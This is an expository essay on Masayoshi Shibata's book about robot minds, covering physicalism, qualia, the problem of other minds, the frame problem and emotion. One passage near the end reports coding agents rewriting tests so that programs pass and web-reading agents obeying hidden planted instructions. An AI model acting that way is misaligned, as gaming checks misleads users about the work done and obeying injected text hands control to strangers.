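# Masayoshi Shibata's "The Robot's Mind: Seven Philosophical Stories"

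## The book, its author and its question

*The Robot's Mind: Seven Philosophical Stories* is a Japanese paperback on the philosophy of mind by Masayoshi Shibata, a philosopher at Kanazawa University. Its subject is whether a robot could have a mind, and Shibata thinks it could. The Japanese title is *ロボットの心 7つの哲学物語* (*Robotto no kokoro: nanatsu no tetsugaku monogatari*). Kodansha published the book in December 2001 in its Gendai Shinsho series.

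These facts all come from Shibata or his university. The full title and the series are in the short biography attached to *ロボットと共に生きるには？* ("How to Live with Robots?"; Shibata 2019), a profile of his research. Shibata's undated university profile, *What Sort of Natural Phenomena is the Mind?*, gives the year and translates the main title as "Minds in Robots". The month comes from *ロボットに心はもてるか* ("Can Robots Have Minds?"; Shibata 2002), a public lecture in Kanazawa on 2 February 2002 in which he promoted his book of "last December". A *shinsho* is a small, cheap paperback, a format that Japanese publishers mostly use for introductions to a subject by specialists. The book was therefore probably meant for general readers, though Shibata does not say so in any of the three sources.

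Searches of open sources found no table of contents, no catalogue entry that lists the seven stories and no review of the book, so the stories' titles, characters and plots remain undocumented. The best clue to their contents is the 2002 lecture, in which Shibata said he had taken two of the book's topics, both common reasons for thinking that robots cannot have minds. One is that a robot is a lump of machinery and so cannot experience anything for itself. The other is that a robot does only what its program prescribes and so lacks the common sense of a twelve-year-old. He said that the two corresponded to "1-1 and 1-2", which could be numbers in the book or on his handout. It is unclear whether each topic has its own story. A smaller clue is Shibata's description of the book, in his university profile, as one small step towards explaining why consciousness exists at all in a physical universe.

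### How Shibata came to robots

Shibata was born in Oita Prefecture in 1953 and taught at Chubu University before moving to Kanazawa. He was an associate professor in the Faculty of Letters there when he gave the lecture, later became a full professor, and by 2017 was a vice-president of the university. He deliberately calls his field "contemporary philosophy". In the 2019 profile, he complains that people in Japan take philosophy to be the study of its own history, whereas Aristotle, Descartes and Kant worked on the newest science of their day and on how it changed the accepted picture of human beings.

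For him, the newest science was cognitive science, which studies thought, emotion and sensation using psychology, brain research and artificial intelligence. His university profile describes the programme as a "thorough naturalization" of the mind, meaning that it treats the mind as part of the physical universe and the result of activity in nerve cells. He came to it through philosophy rather than engineering. As a schoolboy with what he calls a small sense of justice, he suspected that something was wrong with the world and read Hegel and Marx. He then drifted into the philosophy of mind, which studies how the mind relates to the body. He concluded that physical facts come first and settle everything else, and that the brain therefore probably determines the mind. He could not say how it does so, and he recalls that the robot was the ultimate form of that question.

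Shibata began the 2002 lecture with an obvious complaint about this choice. People tell him that nobody knows what the human mind is, so it is hopeless to try to build one into a robot. He agrees that nobody knows, but he thinks that asking whether a robot could have a mind already involves asking what the human mind is and what it does. Anyone who says that robots lack something has to say what humans have, and can then look at the robot again in light of that answer. Shibata describes this movement between human and robot as a zigzag rather than a vicious circle.

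Shibata starts from a loose idea of the mind. When an audience member asked whether philosophers agree on what the mind is, he said no. He explained that one begins with what people ordinarily understand by the word, divides it roughly into logical, sensory and emotional abilities, and makes models of the parts. He joked that philosophy and science have no better method than this patchwork.

### Physicalism

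In the lecture Shibata also said at once which side he was on. He gave what he called a very rough argument that the world is at bottom a collection of physical things, so any phenomenon can be explained and reproduced by putting the right things together and setting them going, however complex they are. The mind is one such phenomenon, so it too can be explained and reproduced. On this argument, anyone who rejects that conclusion has to believe in something extra and non-physical that floats about and interferes with physical things.

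Shibata's daughter liked ghost stories set in schools, and he often watched television programmes about the paranormal himself. He had no objection to them as entertainment, but he found it very hard to believe that spirits exist and affect ordinary events. He argued that anyone who can't believe this should take the opposite view seriously and hold to it consistently, accepting that only physical things exist. Philosophers call this view physicalism. Stated more carefully, it holds that everything that exists is either physical or determined by what is physical.

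This is a good argument against ghosts that push things around. It is weaker against an opponent who accepts that every movement of the body has a physical cause and claims only that conscious experience is something over and above the physical. That opponent doesn't believe in anything non-physical that interferes with the body, so the comparison with ghosts doesn't apply.

Physicalism alone also does not show that robots can have minds. Later in the lecture, Shibata said he takes physicalism to imply that if the same physical organisation or state occurs again, the same sensation occurs with it. He said he cannot prove even this premise and can only ask people to accept it. If they do, it follows that an exact physical copy of a human being, built in a workshop, would feel what the original feels. But a robot made of metal and silicon is not such a copy. Shibata said only that the same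 sensation might also arise from a different physical state, and that physicalism does not tell us whether it could. A physicalist could therefore hold, without contradicting himself, that only living brain tissue produces a mind. Shibata needs another argument to show that robots can have minds, and he looks for it in the way we treat other people's pain.

### Two senses of "mind"

His answer about robots also depends on which of two meanings "mind" has. Shibata explains the difference most clearly in Shibata (2017), a July 2017 talk in *人間がロボットと共生する日* ("The Day Humans Live Together with Robots"), where he uses the example of a driver at a red traffic light. The driver perceives red, combines the perception with what he knows about signals and traffic rules, judges that he must stop, and deliberately brakes.

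No step in this sequence requires a soul. Light travels from the signal to the retina, electrical pulses run along the optic nerve, cells in the visual part of the brain become active, the brain processes the information, and nerves carry a command to the leg muscles. Shibata says that once all this has happened, the perceiving, judging and intending must have happened too, because they are not additional events. So a machine with the same functional connections would have the corresponding psychological functions, and in that sense a mind. Shibata calls this set of psychological functions, which others can study, the third-person mind.

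The step from nerves to machinery relies on functionalism, the view that a state is a judgement or an intention because of its function, whatever it is made of. This view is plausible for judging and intending, and it makes the third-person mind an engineering problem.

Philosophers use the word qualia for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a toothache hurts. Shibata borrows an example from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that you cannot know what the world is like for a bat unless you are one. Shibata thinks the same problem arises between people, because the driver cannot know how the same red light looks to the passenger in the next seat. He calls consciousness and qualia, which only their owner experiences, the first-person mind. He says that we cannot find out whether a robot has qualia, however ingeniously engineers build it and even if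 its psychological functions match a human's exactly.

The two terms are on record from 2017, but it is unknown whether the 2001 book already used them. Shibata certainly drew the distinction in the 2002 lecture, where he mentioned sensors that grade peaches by sweetness. The sensors are faster and more accurate than people, and people who taste the fruit find the grading correct, yet nobody supposes that the sensors taste anything sweet.

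### What a story can show

Shibata's reasons for putting such matters into stories are easiest to see in his review *小説仕立ての科学哲学入門書* ("An Introduction to the Philosophy of Science in the Form of a Novel"). It discusses a book by Yasuhiko Tomida of Kyoto University about the busy summer of a fictional philosopher of science named Kashiwagi. The review is undated but probably older than Shibata's own book, since he signed it as an associate professor and mentions *Sophie's World*, Jostein Gaarder's novel about the history of philosophy, as a bestseller still being reprinted.

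Tomida's book consists of conversations, modelled on Plato's dialogues, between Kashiwagi, who looks a good deal like Tomida, and his students. The conversations introduce standard problems in the philosophy of science, such as whether what scientists observe depends on the theory they already hold. Shibata was pleased that a generation of philosophers had arrived who could write in this style with ease and without lowering the standard, though he did not think the book's claims were revolutionary.

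He remembered the philosophy lectures of his student days as stiff, dull expositions of doctrine in which the teachers never spoke in their own voice. Professors, he wrote, had got drunk on praise such as "difficult" and "profound" and had neglected to ask their own questions in their own words. He was also critical of the public, and saw behind the current philosophy boom people who wanted comfort and would go to great lengths to avoid thinking for themselves. He thought Tomida's book at last treated Kuhn, Quine and Davidson, three giants of recent American philosophy, as material for one's own thinking rather than as saints to follow. He also liked that Tomida argued for his own positions, which writers of introductions often avoid doing.

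He thought dialogue was fine, but he asked that Tomida's next introduction to philosophy be a real novel, and if possible a detective story.

*Seven Philosophical Stories* may be Shibata's attempt to write the kind of fiction he had called for. This is a guess, because it is not known whether the stories have plots and characters or are problems told through imagined cases, like those in his lecture. Either way, he wanted to use fiction to do philosophy, though fiction can do only part of that work.

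In the 2017 talk, Shibata says that a writer of science fiction, or anyone who supposes something contrary to fact, describes a possible world, which is a combination of laws, individuals and events that involves no contradiction. There is a possible world with a physics other than Einstein's, and one in which Donald Trump did not become president. On this account, a story is a good way to answer someone who says that a thing is inconceivable, because a coherent story shows that the idea of the thing contains no contradiction. But the storyteller also chooses the laws of the story's world. A novelist can decree that a robot feels pain, and the decree is no evidence about robots in the actual world.

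A story also cannot show which possible world is ours. Shibata lists a world like Plato's, in which matter depends on mind, a world like Descartes's, in which the two exist independently, and a physicalist world, in which mind depends on matter. He places us in the physicalist world, where he sees two possibilities. Qualia might be "rootless", with no tie to physical facts, or they might supervene on those facts, which means that two beings could not differ in their experience without differing physically. Most philosophers would not call the rootless world physicalist. Shibata believes that qualia supervene on physical facts in our world and that everyday life gives many reasonable grounds for thinking so, but he admits that no argument for this is decisive.

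Philosophers who disagree can also use the same story, which does not by itself settle their disagreement. In his university profile, Shibata imagines a "zombie universe" that is physically identical to ours but has no consciousness or qualia. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers uses cases of this kind to argue that physicalism is false because, if such a universe is possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about experience. Shibata, who remains a physicalist, asks why our universe has consciousness when a universe without it would apparently run just as well.

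A vivid thought experiment can make matters worse. In the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and understands none of what he writes. Searle aimed the case at "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Yukihiro Nobuhara, in *強い AI* ("Strong AI"), says the scenario makes Searle's criticism strikingly clear, but notes that the objections have never stopped, although Searle tried to answer several of them in his original 1980 paper. One familiar objection is that the man is only part of the system. Because the story focuses on the man, the reader never asks whether the whole room might understand.

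Shibata's aim in 2002 was fairly modest. He took reasons people give for denying minds to robots and tried to bring the robot up to "even" with the human, without trying to prove that any robot, existing or future, is conscious. On common sense, he conceded that nobody had a complete solution and hoped to show only that the problem need not rule out a robot mind. On sensation, getting even means asking whether our confidence in other people's feelings rests on anything that a robot could not also supply. The philosopher Keith Frankish pairs humans and robots in the same way in a short story, *What Is It Like To Be A Bot?*, whose title plays on Nagel's bat. In it he explores whether anyone can know that either has a mind. Treating humans and robots alike could also lead us to doubt other people's minds as we doubt the robot's, so Shibata has to give a reason for trusting the robot as we trust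 other people instead.

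## Can a robot feel? The argument from other people's minds

The peach sensor grades sweetness without tasting anything, which makes the case for robot feeling look hopeless. In the 2002 lecture, Shibata accepted that doing a job and feeling something seem to be different things. Even if a robot reacted to its surroundings exactly as a person does, its reactions would not show that it feels. Once people learn that something is a robot, they conclude that it is only moving mechanically and experiences nothing.

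Parents never conclude this about their own children. When a child has a toothache, they worry, comfort the child and go to the doctor together. Shibata asked how the parents know that the tooth hurts.

### The tooth and the chalk

When people tell someone with a toothache "I know how that feels, I've had it too", they are remembering their own toothache. Shibata imagined a surgeon connecting the pain nerve from another person's bad tooth to your brain, so that you feel pain when the tooth gets worse. You still couldn't tell whether you were feeling the other person's pain, because you would need to know their pain already to compare it with the new one, and the connection gives you only the new one. In effect, you have acquired a second bad tooth. Shibata concluded that sensation is private, meaning that nobody can check another person's sensation by having it.

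The same goes for chocolate. You give someone a piece that you find sweet, they agree it's sweet, and you both move on to another subject. Shibata found this slightly creepy and thought common sense stops us from dwelling on it, because otherwise nobody could get through the day.

He also used to tease his students by pointing at something white and insisting that it was red. The scientifically minded ones offered to measure the light, since a red thing would reflect light of about 750 nanometres. Shibata accepted any measurement they liked, and claimed only that he saw red when this light reached his retina and his brain cells responded as they did. Any further evidence from a doctor or a physicist just added detail about the conditions under which he saw red. The sharpest students instead accused him of having learned Japanese badly. They thought he saw what everybody sees but used the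 wrong word for it.

He answered with a case in which everyone uses the right word. Two people look at a stick of white chalk. One has a sensation of red and the other of blue, but each has called that sensation "white" since childhood. Both say the chalk is white, and nothing they say will ever reveal the difference. Opening their skulls would not reveal it either, because sensations of red and blue cannot be seen in brain tissue. Shibata hoped that their brain cells would at least behave differently, but even if they did, the difference would not show which colour each person sees.

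If the test for feeling is a check from inside, other people fail it just as the robot does. Shibata saw two possible responses. One is solipsism, the view that only one's own mind can be known to exist, or that only it exists. He thought nobody could refute solipsism by finding a contradiction in it, but that it was impossible to take seriously in ordinary life. Cottrell (1999) opens a paper on zombies with a passage in which Wittgenstein dares the reader to try telling himself, in the street, that the children over there are mere automata. The other response, which Shibata called liberalism, is to treat robots and other people alike. He told his audience that, as far as the inside check goes, they were in the same position as C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*.

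### Why brain science does not break the tie

One might argue that scientists could show from outside that a computer has no experiences, since they evidently know a good deal about which brain states go with which experiences. Anaesthetists reliably stop pain, for example, and psychiatric drugs bring many mental illnesses under some control.

Shibata replied that such knowledge has to begin with a researcher asking "Does it hurt?", "Is it numb?" or "What does it look like?" and matching the answer to a state of the brain or body. The researcher has to accept these first pairings without explaining them. Later work can vary and combine them and explain complicated cases by simple ones, but physiology alone could never have supplied the starting point. The finished science therefore cannot rule out the case of the two people with the chalk.

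The first half of this is hard to dispute. In *現象性へのアクセス* ("Access to Phenomenality"), the philosopher Koji Ota notes that we often rely on reports, verbal or otherwise, to know what others are conscious of. Naoki Usui makes a related point in a 2016 review of Takayuki Suzuki's book on consciousness: thought experiments such as the zombie suggest that no amount of detail about neural mechanisms would show why those mechanisms go together with experience. The problem is still open, and Kind (2026) reports in the encyclopedia entry *Qualia* that many philosophers have argued that even a complete neuroscience would leave the felt side of experience unexplained.

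But a pairing can be well supported even if nobody can explain it. People knew that willow bark eases pain long before anyone knew why. Shibata is right that brain science can't rule out the chalk case with certainty, but that doesn't make it as likely as its opposite. This distinction matters when the comparison moves to robots.

### The forty-eighth pain

Shibata then granted his opponent a "complete medicine", in which doctors know of exactly 47 types of brain state that produce pain in human beings and believe there are no others. A patient arrives with a throbbing headache, and the doctors test for all 47 states and find none. The patient isn't lying. The doctors could say that the patient only believes it hurts and should go home and rest. The patient will answer that it hurts all the same, as Shibata thought any sensible person would. The medicine was therefore incomplete, and the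 doctors have to add a 48th state to the list.

One patient is enough to show that the doctors, however much they knew about the hardware, were never entitled to say in advance that pain could occur only there. Pain in this story already has many physical bases, so it is a small example of multiple realizability, the claim that different physical states or materials can produce the same kind of mental state.

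Shibata conceded that the range so far is narrow, since all 48 are states of a human nervous system. To widen it, he imagined that we meet aliens, translate their language and negotiate with them, and then discover that the organ they use as a brain is quite unlike ours. He thought we would say that different tissue produces their minds, not that they have no minds. A robot's mechanism is hard, unlike a wet brain, and has no evolutionary history, but Shibata regarded it as one more material in which a mind might occur. Its devices would produce the robot's own kind of sensations and thoughts, and roboticists would have a new fact to record, as the doctors did.

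The case depends on the patient's authority about their own experience. Shibata returned to this twenty years later in *物理主義の下での重ね描き多元論（その2･･･緑内障）* ("Overlay Pluralism under Physicalism, Part 2: Glaucoma"), a November 2022 talk that starts from his own failing eyesight. He argued that nobody can correct an experience, though people often correct their reports of experience. Someone may say that a coffee is as bitter as Blue Mountain, then decide that it was a little more acidic than that. A doctor may therefore ask the headache patient whether "pain" is the right word, but the doctor can't declare that the patient feels nothing. Phantom limb pain is a real case of this kind. People who have lost an arm or a leg may feel severe pain in it for years, and the pain is genuine even though its cause lies only in the brain.

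### What functions leave out

None of this removes the worry from the sensor example that a thing can perform a function and feel nothing. In the 2017 talk, Shibata used Nagel's bat to argue that there is more to the mind than its functions, and he named three arguments from Chalmers that develop the point: inverted qualia, absent qualia and zombies.

Yukihiro Nobuhara explains where the first two come from in *感覚質の欠如と逆転は可能か* ("Are Absent and Inverted Qualia Possible?"; 1993). A functionalist defines pain by its causes, such as a needle prick or a stepped-on foot, and its effects, such as the belief that one is in pain, the wish for relief, a grimace, and the words "it hurts". Yet what makes a state pain seems to be how it feels. If function and feeling are quite different kinds of thing, another state could apparently have the same causes and effects as pain but feel different (inverted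 qualia) or feel like nothing (absent qualia). The chalk is a case of inversion. A robot with absent qualia would be like the peach sensor, but with a larger vocabulary.

Zombies are a more extreme case. *Describing zombies* presents Chalmers's argument that the logical possibility of a zombie universe is enough to show that materialism is false.

Physicalists often reply that logical possibility is too weak to support this conclusion. This reply appears in a summary of Nobuhara's research in KAKEN (2003), the Japanese database of publicly funded research. To show that no natural science of consciousness is possible, the opponent must show that zombies are really possible, not just that the concept of a zombie makes sense. Someone who knows no chemistry can describe water that isn't H2O without contradicting himself, but if water is H2O, no such water could exist.

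Zombies are mostly a distraction in the case of robots, though, because a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person and a robot is not. A physicalist who rules out zombies still has to deal with absent qualia. And Chalmers accepts that zombies are logically possible but thinks that, in the actual world, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious.

In 2017, Shibata replied that experience supervenes on physical facts, though he had no decisive argument for this. He was also inconsistent about what fixes experience. In the Japanese text of his talk it is the underlying "physical and psychological" state, while in the English version the psychological state is enough. If experience depends on the physical state, it follows that physical duplicates feel alike, but nothing follows about silicon. If it depends on psychological functions, then a robot that functions as we do also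 feels as we do. Only this second claim supports the view that robots can feel, and absent qualia are the counterexample to it. Shibata defends it by saying that we tacitly assume it whenever we meet someone, but we acquired that habit among people and animals.

By 2022 he was more explicit about the status of such claims. In *物理主義の下での重ね描き多元論（その1･･･幻覚）* ("Overlay Pluralism under Physicalism, Part 1: Hallucination"), he held that a theory of what exists can include the claim that something exists without an account of how anyone knows it. In the glaucoma talk he added that nobody can prove his kind of physicalism, and that we should judge it by how well it makes sense of science and common sense as a whole. This is a reasonable way to defend a picture of the world, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular robot is in pain.

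### Equal ignorance and unequal evidence

You cannot have a robot's sensations or another person's, and Shibata moves from there to treating the two alike. This is the weakest step in the argument. Your neighbour has nerves like yours, grew from an embryo as you did, and shares your ancestry. You know from your own case that a body of this type feels pain when someone treads on its foot. One case is a small sample, but it would be very odd if you were the only one to feel anything among billions of beings built the same way. It would not be odd for a robot to wince and feel nothing if its engineers had built it to wince.

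A defender of Shibata can answer that in daily life nobody examines other people's nerves before believing they are conscious. Toshiaki Suzuki describes this belief as an analogy from outward behaviour, perhaps with some primitive empathy mixed in. He also reports the suggestion that other people may merely be passing a Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse so well that a judge takes it for a human. If we go only on behaviour, a robot that behaves as well deserves the same trust. This is a fair description of how people form the belief, but they also take for granted that the other person is the same sort of creature as they are. Shibata observed at the start that people change their minds when they learn that the "person" is a robot, and they do so because they can no longer make that assumption.

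His later work strengthens this objection. In the glaucoma talk he imagines a god who knows every physical fact but has no experiences of its own. This god could never work out what anyone feels. Someone who does have experiences could predict other people's from a physical description, but only by assuming that similar things happen in similar conditions, which Shibata calls an arbitrary extrapolation from one's own case. The extrapolation becomes less reliable as the other body becomes less like one's own, and a robot's body is about as different as a body can be. In the same talk, Shibata says that we make a body an "other" by recognising it as the owner of a private world like our own, and that the real solipsist is a person who lacks this attitude. People could adopt this attitude towards robots, but they could be wrong to do so.

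The example of the headache patient has the same problem. The doctors add a 48th state because the person complaining is a human being, whom they already believed could feel pain and who has presumably used the word correctly before. A thermostat with a loudspeaker that plays "it hurts" whenever the room gets warm is in none of the 47 states either, but no doctor would add a 48th for it. So the example shows how to extend the list for a being that we already believe can feel, whereas the question about the robot is whether it can feel at all. The aliens are an intermediate case, because they share no ancestors with us, but they evolved, and if they talk about pain, they did not learn to do so from us. The robot has neither point in its favour, and Shibata mentions its lack of an evolutionary history only in passing.

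Multiple realizability is the claim that a mind could occur in more than one material. It doesn't specify which materials, so it doesn't give us as much reason to believe that a robot feels as that a neighbour does. Steam engines and electric motors can both pull a train, but a cardboard box can't. Still, Shibata only wanted to put the robot on an equal footing with other people. He successfully answers the objection that a machine cannot feel because it is a machine, since that objection assumes we know in advance where feeling can't occur. But he doesn't answer someone who says that we have much less reason to believe in a robot's feelings than in a neighbour's.

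### Searle and the powers of the brain

Searle had a positive reason for doubt. He regarded consciousness as a biological phenomenon that brains cause, much as stomachs cause digestion. A computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of a brain to feel pain. On this view, the peach sensor cannot experience taste because it has the wrong kind of insides, and a better program would not change that.

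Searle allowed that an artefact not made of living tissue would have a mind if it had the same causal powers as the brain, so he and Shibata disagree about which powers matter. Chalmers gives the best reply to Searle. He imagines a woman with toothache whose nerve cells are replaced one by one with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the cells did. Her behaviour never changes, and she is still complaining about the tooth when no cells are left. If the chips cannot produce feeling, her pain must have faded or stopped while she sincerely insisted that it was as bad as ever. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.

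Searle considered cases like this and accepted that the feeling might fade while the behaviour stayed the same. The chips guarantee the complaints, so on his view the complaints don't prove that any feeling remains. That is consistent, but he then needs some other way to find out which physical powers produce feeling, and researchers have always started from what people report. Chalmers's reply needs no special assumption about robots, but it covers only a machine that copies the brain's workings cell by cell, not a robot that produces the same behaviour in a different way.

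A theory of what feeling is would help, and biologically minded researchers now offer several. Ogusa and Niikawa (2024) survey the theories of Ginsburg and Jablonka and of Feinberg and Mallatt, and compare their accounts of the signature, nature and function of consciousness. Takayuki Suzuki's theory, as Usui explains it, holds that conscious experience is a basic kind of representation. A creature that has it can respond to distant things, such as a predator, instead of only to what touches its senses. Suzuki writes about living things, but one might apply the idea to machines. The peach sensor would fail this test, since it only reacts to the fruit in front of it and has no life of its own to protect. A robot that represented distant dangers and acted to avoid them would be a better candidate. Usui doubts that Suzuki's premises support everything he concludes about qualia, so this test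 is not settled either.

### When a machine says that it hurts

Shibata's doctors believed the headache patient, but a language model can now describe a headache as well as any patient. It learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people describing what they feel, so it would produce convincing reports of pain whether or not it felt any. Those reports are therefore very weak evidence that it feels pain. Its denials are no better as evidence, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings.

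Shibata's own view raises a further difficulty. In December 2021 he defended epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing. He also wrote that a person in pain wants any theory to start from the fact that it hurts. But if epiphenomenalism is true, the pain does not cause the words "it hurts". A brain state causes both, and the words are good evidence of the pain only because the two occur together in human beings. A machine's words would be good evidence only if the same were true of machines, which is what we were trying to learn from its report.

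Some machine reports of experience would be better evidence than others. If engineers kept all human talk about experience out of a system's training and it talked about experience anyway, imitation would not explain it. A report would also be better evidence if it tracked a change that experimenters had secretly made inside the system. But this would show only that the machine can monitor its own states, an ability that belongs to what Shibata calls the third-person mind.

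## Common sense, the frame problem and the work of emotion

The other objection Shibata took up in 2002 was that robots lack common sense. He traced this objection to the frame problem, the problem of how a reasoner ignores what is irrelevant without first checking that it is irrelevant. Before writing the book, he led a grant-funded project with Tadashi Mino on the frame problem in language understanding, from 1997 to 1999.

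Shibata asked how you can avoid thinking about what you needn't think about without first thinking about it. Someone who opens a door and steps outside doesn't check that gravity is as strong as yesterday or that the air still contains oxygen. People ignore such things, and he wanted to know how a robot could do the same.

### The battery and the bomb

Shibata explained the frame problem with a story from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). He called its robots R1, R2 and R3, whereas Dennett called them R1, R1D1 and R2D1, after R2-D2 from *Star Wars*.

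R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. It finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and works out that pulling the wagon will bring the battery out. It gets the wagon out in time, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had failed to infer that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out too.

The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. When the bomb explodes, R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

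The designers' next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant to the task. They find it sitting outside the room. When they shout at it to do something, it replies that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", and the bomb goes off, destroying its battery. The labels don't help because R2D1 has to examine each implication before labelling it, so it does at least as much work as R1D1.

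As Dennett points out, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, the AI researchers who coined the term "frame problem", used it for a narrower problem, that of representing a changing world in logic. In a simple logical system, a programmer has to state separately that pulling the wagon doesn't change the colour of the walls, that it doesn't change the size of the room, and so on. With 100 actions and 100 properties, this can take nearly 10,000 statements. Logicians later found compact ways to state that an action changes only what it is known to change. That would shorten R1D1's list of axioms, but it wouldn't help R1D1 select the consequences worth working out before the bomb went off. Dennett and Shibata are both concerned with this wider problem, in which time matters. Dennett remarks that a creature that could solve any problem given a million years would not be intelligent at all.

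### Other things being equal

Shibata blamed the robots' troubles on classical AI, which works by applying explicit rules to symbols. What is relevant depends on the situation, so no set of rules can settle it in advance for every case. It matters whether the bomb is on the wagon, beside it or in a corner of the room, but in another situation the bomb's position might not matter at all.

People manage with rules that fit typical cases, and apply them elsewhere "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*, as philosophers of science say. Nobody can list the other things, but Shibata thought the beauty of the phrase was that nobody has to, and people still cope when something unusual happens. A programmer can't just write the phrase into a robot's instructions, because the robot needs to be told what to do in each case. Shibata imagined a robot that goes to the supermarket for ice cream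 and keeps looking for it for hours, whatever disaster happens around it.

The programmer could try to store every exception, along with the exceptions to the exceptions, or have the robot compute them as needed, but the amount of data or computation would explode. If 30 circumstances might each be present or absent, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, and any of them might call for a different exception. Most will not, but the robot would need the common sense it lacks to know which ones matter.

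This dilemma is less strict than it sounds. By 2002 AI researchers had long had logics with default rules, which let a program assume that a bird can fly unless it has information to the contrary. A default rule is a decent formal version of "other things being equal", and its author doesn't have to list the exceptions. But the program still has to check whether any of its information contradicts the default. If it has a great deal of information to check, it faces the same problem as R2D1.

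IBM's Deep Blue, a classical program, beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Shibata argued that this was only an apparent counterexample because the program's world contained nothing but chess. The number of possible games is enormous, but the rules fix what can happen in them. When people play chess, a cat may run across the board, a mother may order the players to bed, or a relative may phone to call everyone over to celebrate her getting into university. Deep Blue had to handle none of this, and Shibata called it a computer with a single talent.

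Shibata found support in the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the classical view that thinking is computation over symbols. By Shibata's account, even Fodor saw no way through the frame problem until some genius came up with a new mechanism of computation. As Shibata explains in a later paper, *機能する感情・幻想する感情* ("Functioning Emotions, Illusory Emotions"), Fodor held that specialised systems such as vision each deal with a limited domain, and that some central system must have access to information from several domains at once. This makes the frame problem acute, because a central system that can draw on everything needs some way to determine what to leave out. Still, Fodor's admission shows only that nobody had found a classical solution, which is weaker than Shibata's claim that one is almost impossible.

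In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to relevance that depends on context. He reports that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, traces the problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. If Dreyfus is right, replacing the rules with another kind of representation will not be enough. Shibata's diagnosis is narrower and leaves engineers more options.

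Shibata also lowered the standard for robots. People do not fully solve the frame problem either, and he thought it strange to expect anyone to respond perfectly to every departure from the normal. We too are slow and clumsy when something sudden happens, though much less so than the robots in the story. Dennett likewise calls the frame problem everyone's problem and credits AI research with discovering it. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect common sense from a robot, but it doesn't explain how people do as well as they do. To explain that, Shibata turned to networks and emotions.

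### Networks in place of rules

Connectionism is the approach that computes with networks of simple units trained on examples. In October 2006, Shibata and the engineer Hiroshi Tsukimoto of Tokyo Denki University showed slides that set out how a unit works. A unit with three inputs *X*, *Y* and *Z* produces the output

*T* = *S*(*w*₁*X* + *w*₂*Y* + *w*₃*Z* − *h*).

The weights *w* determine how much each input counts, *h* is a threshold, and *S* is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. To train a network of such units, one starts with more or less arbitrary weights, lets the network compute an output, compares it with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, working backwards from the output. One repeats this many times. One of their examples was a network that reads the digits of postcodes.

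In the 2002 lecture, Shibata described a network that learns to name the person in a photograph. It contains no rule about noses, and he found it rather eerie that nobody could say what principle it worked on. Its handling of exceptions impressed him most. If the input is slightly unusual, the output shifts slightly too, so the network copes with a case that no one foresaw. He said that such networks seemed to overcome the frame problem easily.

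The formula explains this behaviour, because a small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the total and therefore in the output. But common sense often requires a large change of plan in response to a small difference. Moving the bomb half a metre, from the wagon to the floor, turns R1's fatal plan into a good one. A network can learn such sharp distinctions, but only if its training prepares it for them. The face network is also a poor example for Shibata's purpose, because its designers have already decided that only photographs matter, so it works in a closed world, as Deep Blue does.

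Training fills a gap that Dennett found in older theories of learning. The Scottish philosopher David Hume explained learning as the forming of habitual paths between ideas. Dennett imagines a girl whose parents spank her whenever she reaches into the cookie jar. She comes to connect cookies with pain, and stops. Hume took it for granted that ideas have effects that suit their meanings, so his theory doesn't explain why the idea of pain makes her stop rather than recite poetry or spin on one foot. A trained network at least has a mechanism for this, since training keeps changing the connections that lead to wrong outputs.

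Networks have since done much of what Shibata hoped. The large language models of 2025 and 2026 are trained networks with billions of weights, and no programmer wrote rules about wagons for them. If you describe R1's plan to one, it will answer that the bomb will come along too. This is weak evidence, because Dennett's story is almost certainly in its training text, but these models also handle new stories about different objects and dangers. They can handle vague requests and, when working as programming agents, pick out the few files that matter from thousands. Unlike chess, these tasks have no rules that limit in advance what a program must consider.

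Language models examine irrelevant things too. In the usual design, called a transformer, the network scores each earlier word in a text by its relevance to the word being processed. For a text of 10,000 words, that means about 50 million comparisons each time the network carries out this operation. It escapes R2D1's fate because each comparison is simple arithmetic and the hardware does huge numbers of them at once. What the network learned in training is also already in its weights, so it doesn't have to search through a list of facts. On Shibata's definition, this is arguably a way round the frame problem rather than a solution to it, though it would be good enough for a robot that had to act before a bomb went off.

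The remaining failures are more like the ice-cream robot's. Coding agents told to make a program pass its tests have sometimes rewritten the tests. Agents that read web pages have sometimes followed instructions that a stranger had hidden there, unrelated to the user's request. When asked, a model that rewrites the tests can often correctly answer that the user would not have wanted this. It has the relevant knowledge, but the knowledge doesn't control what it does. A robot in a real kitchen also has to notice the bomb, and success with text and software is only indirect evidence that it would.

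### The tiger in the grass

Shibata's other proposal starts from evolution. When an animal sees something move in the grass, its life depends on judging accurately whether it is a tiger or only the wind. It also has to judge quickly, because the tiger will eat it if it waits to collect more data. Shibata argued that speed has to come first when the two conflict, though an animal that acted at random would not last long either. So evolution should have produced a way of handling information that is fairly rational but doesn't calculate, and emotion was the only candidate he could think of.

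He expected people to object that emotions make us irrational. He answered that emotion may have evolved to settle conflicts between different parts of the mind, such as one concerned with time and another with accuracy. In *Functioning Emotions*, Shibata adds that present-day AI has no reason of its own to stop a search. It doesn't know what its calculation is for, since nothing threatens its survival.

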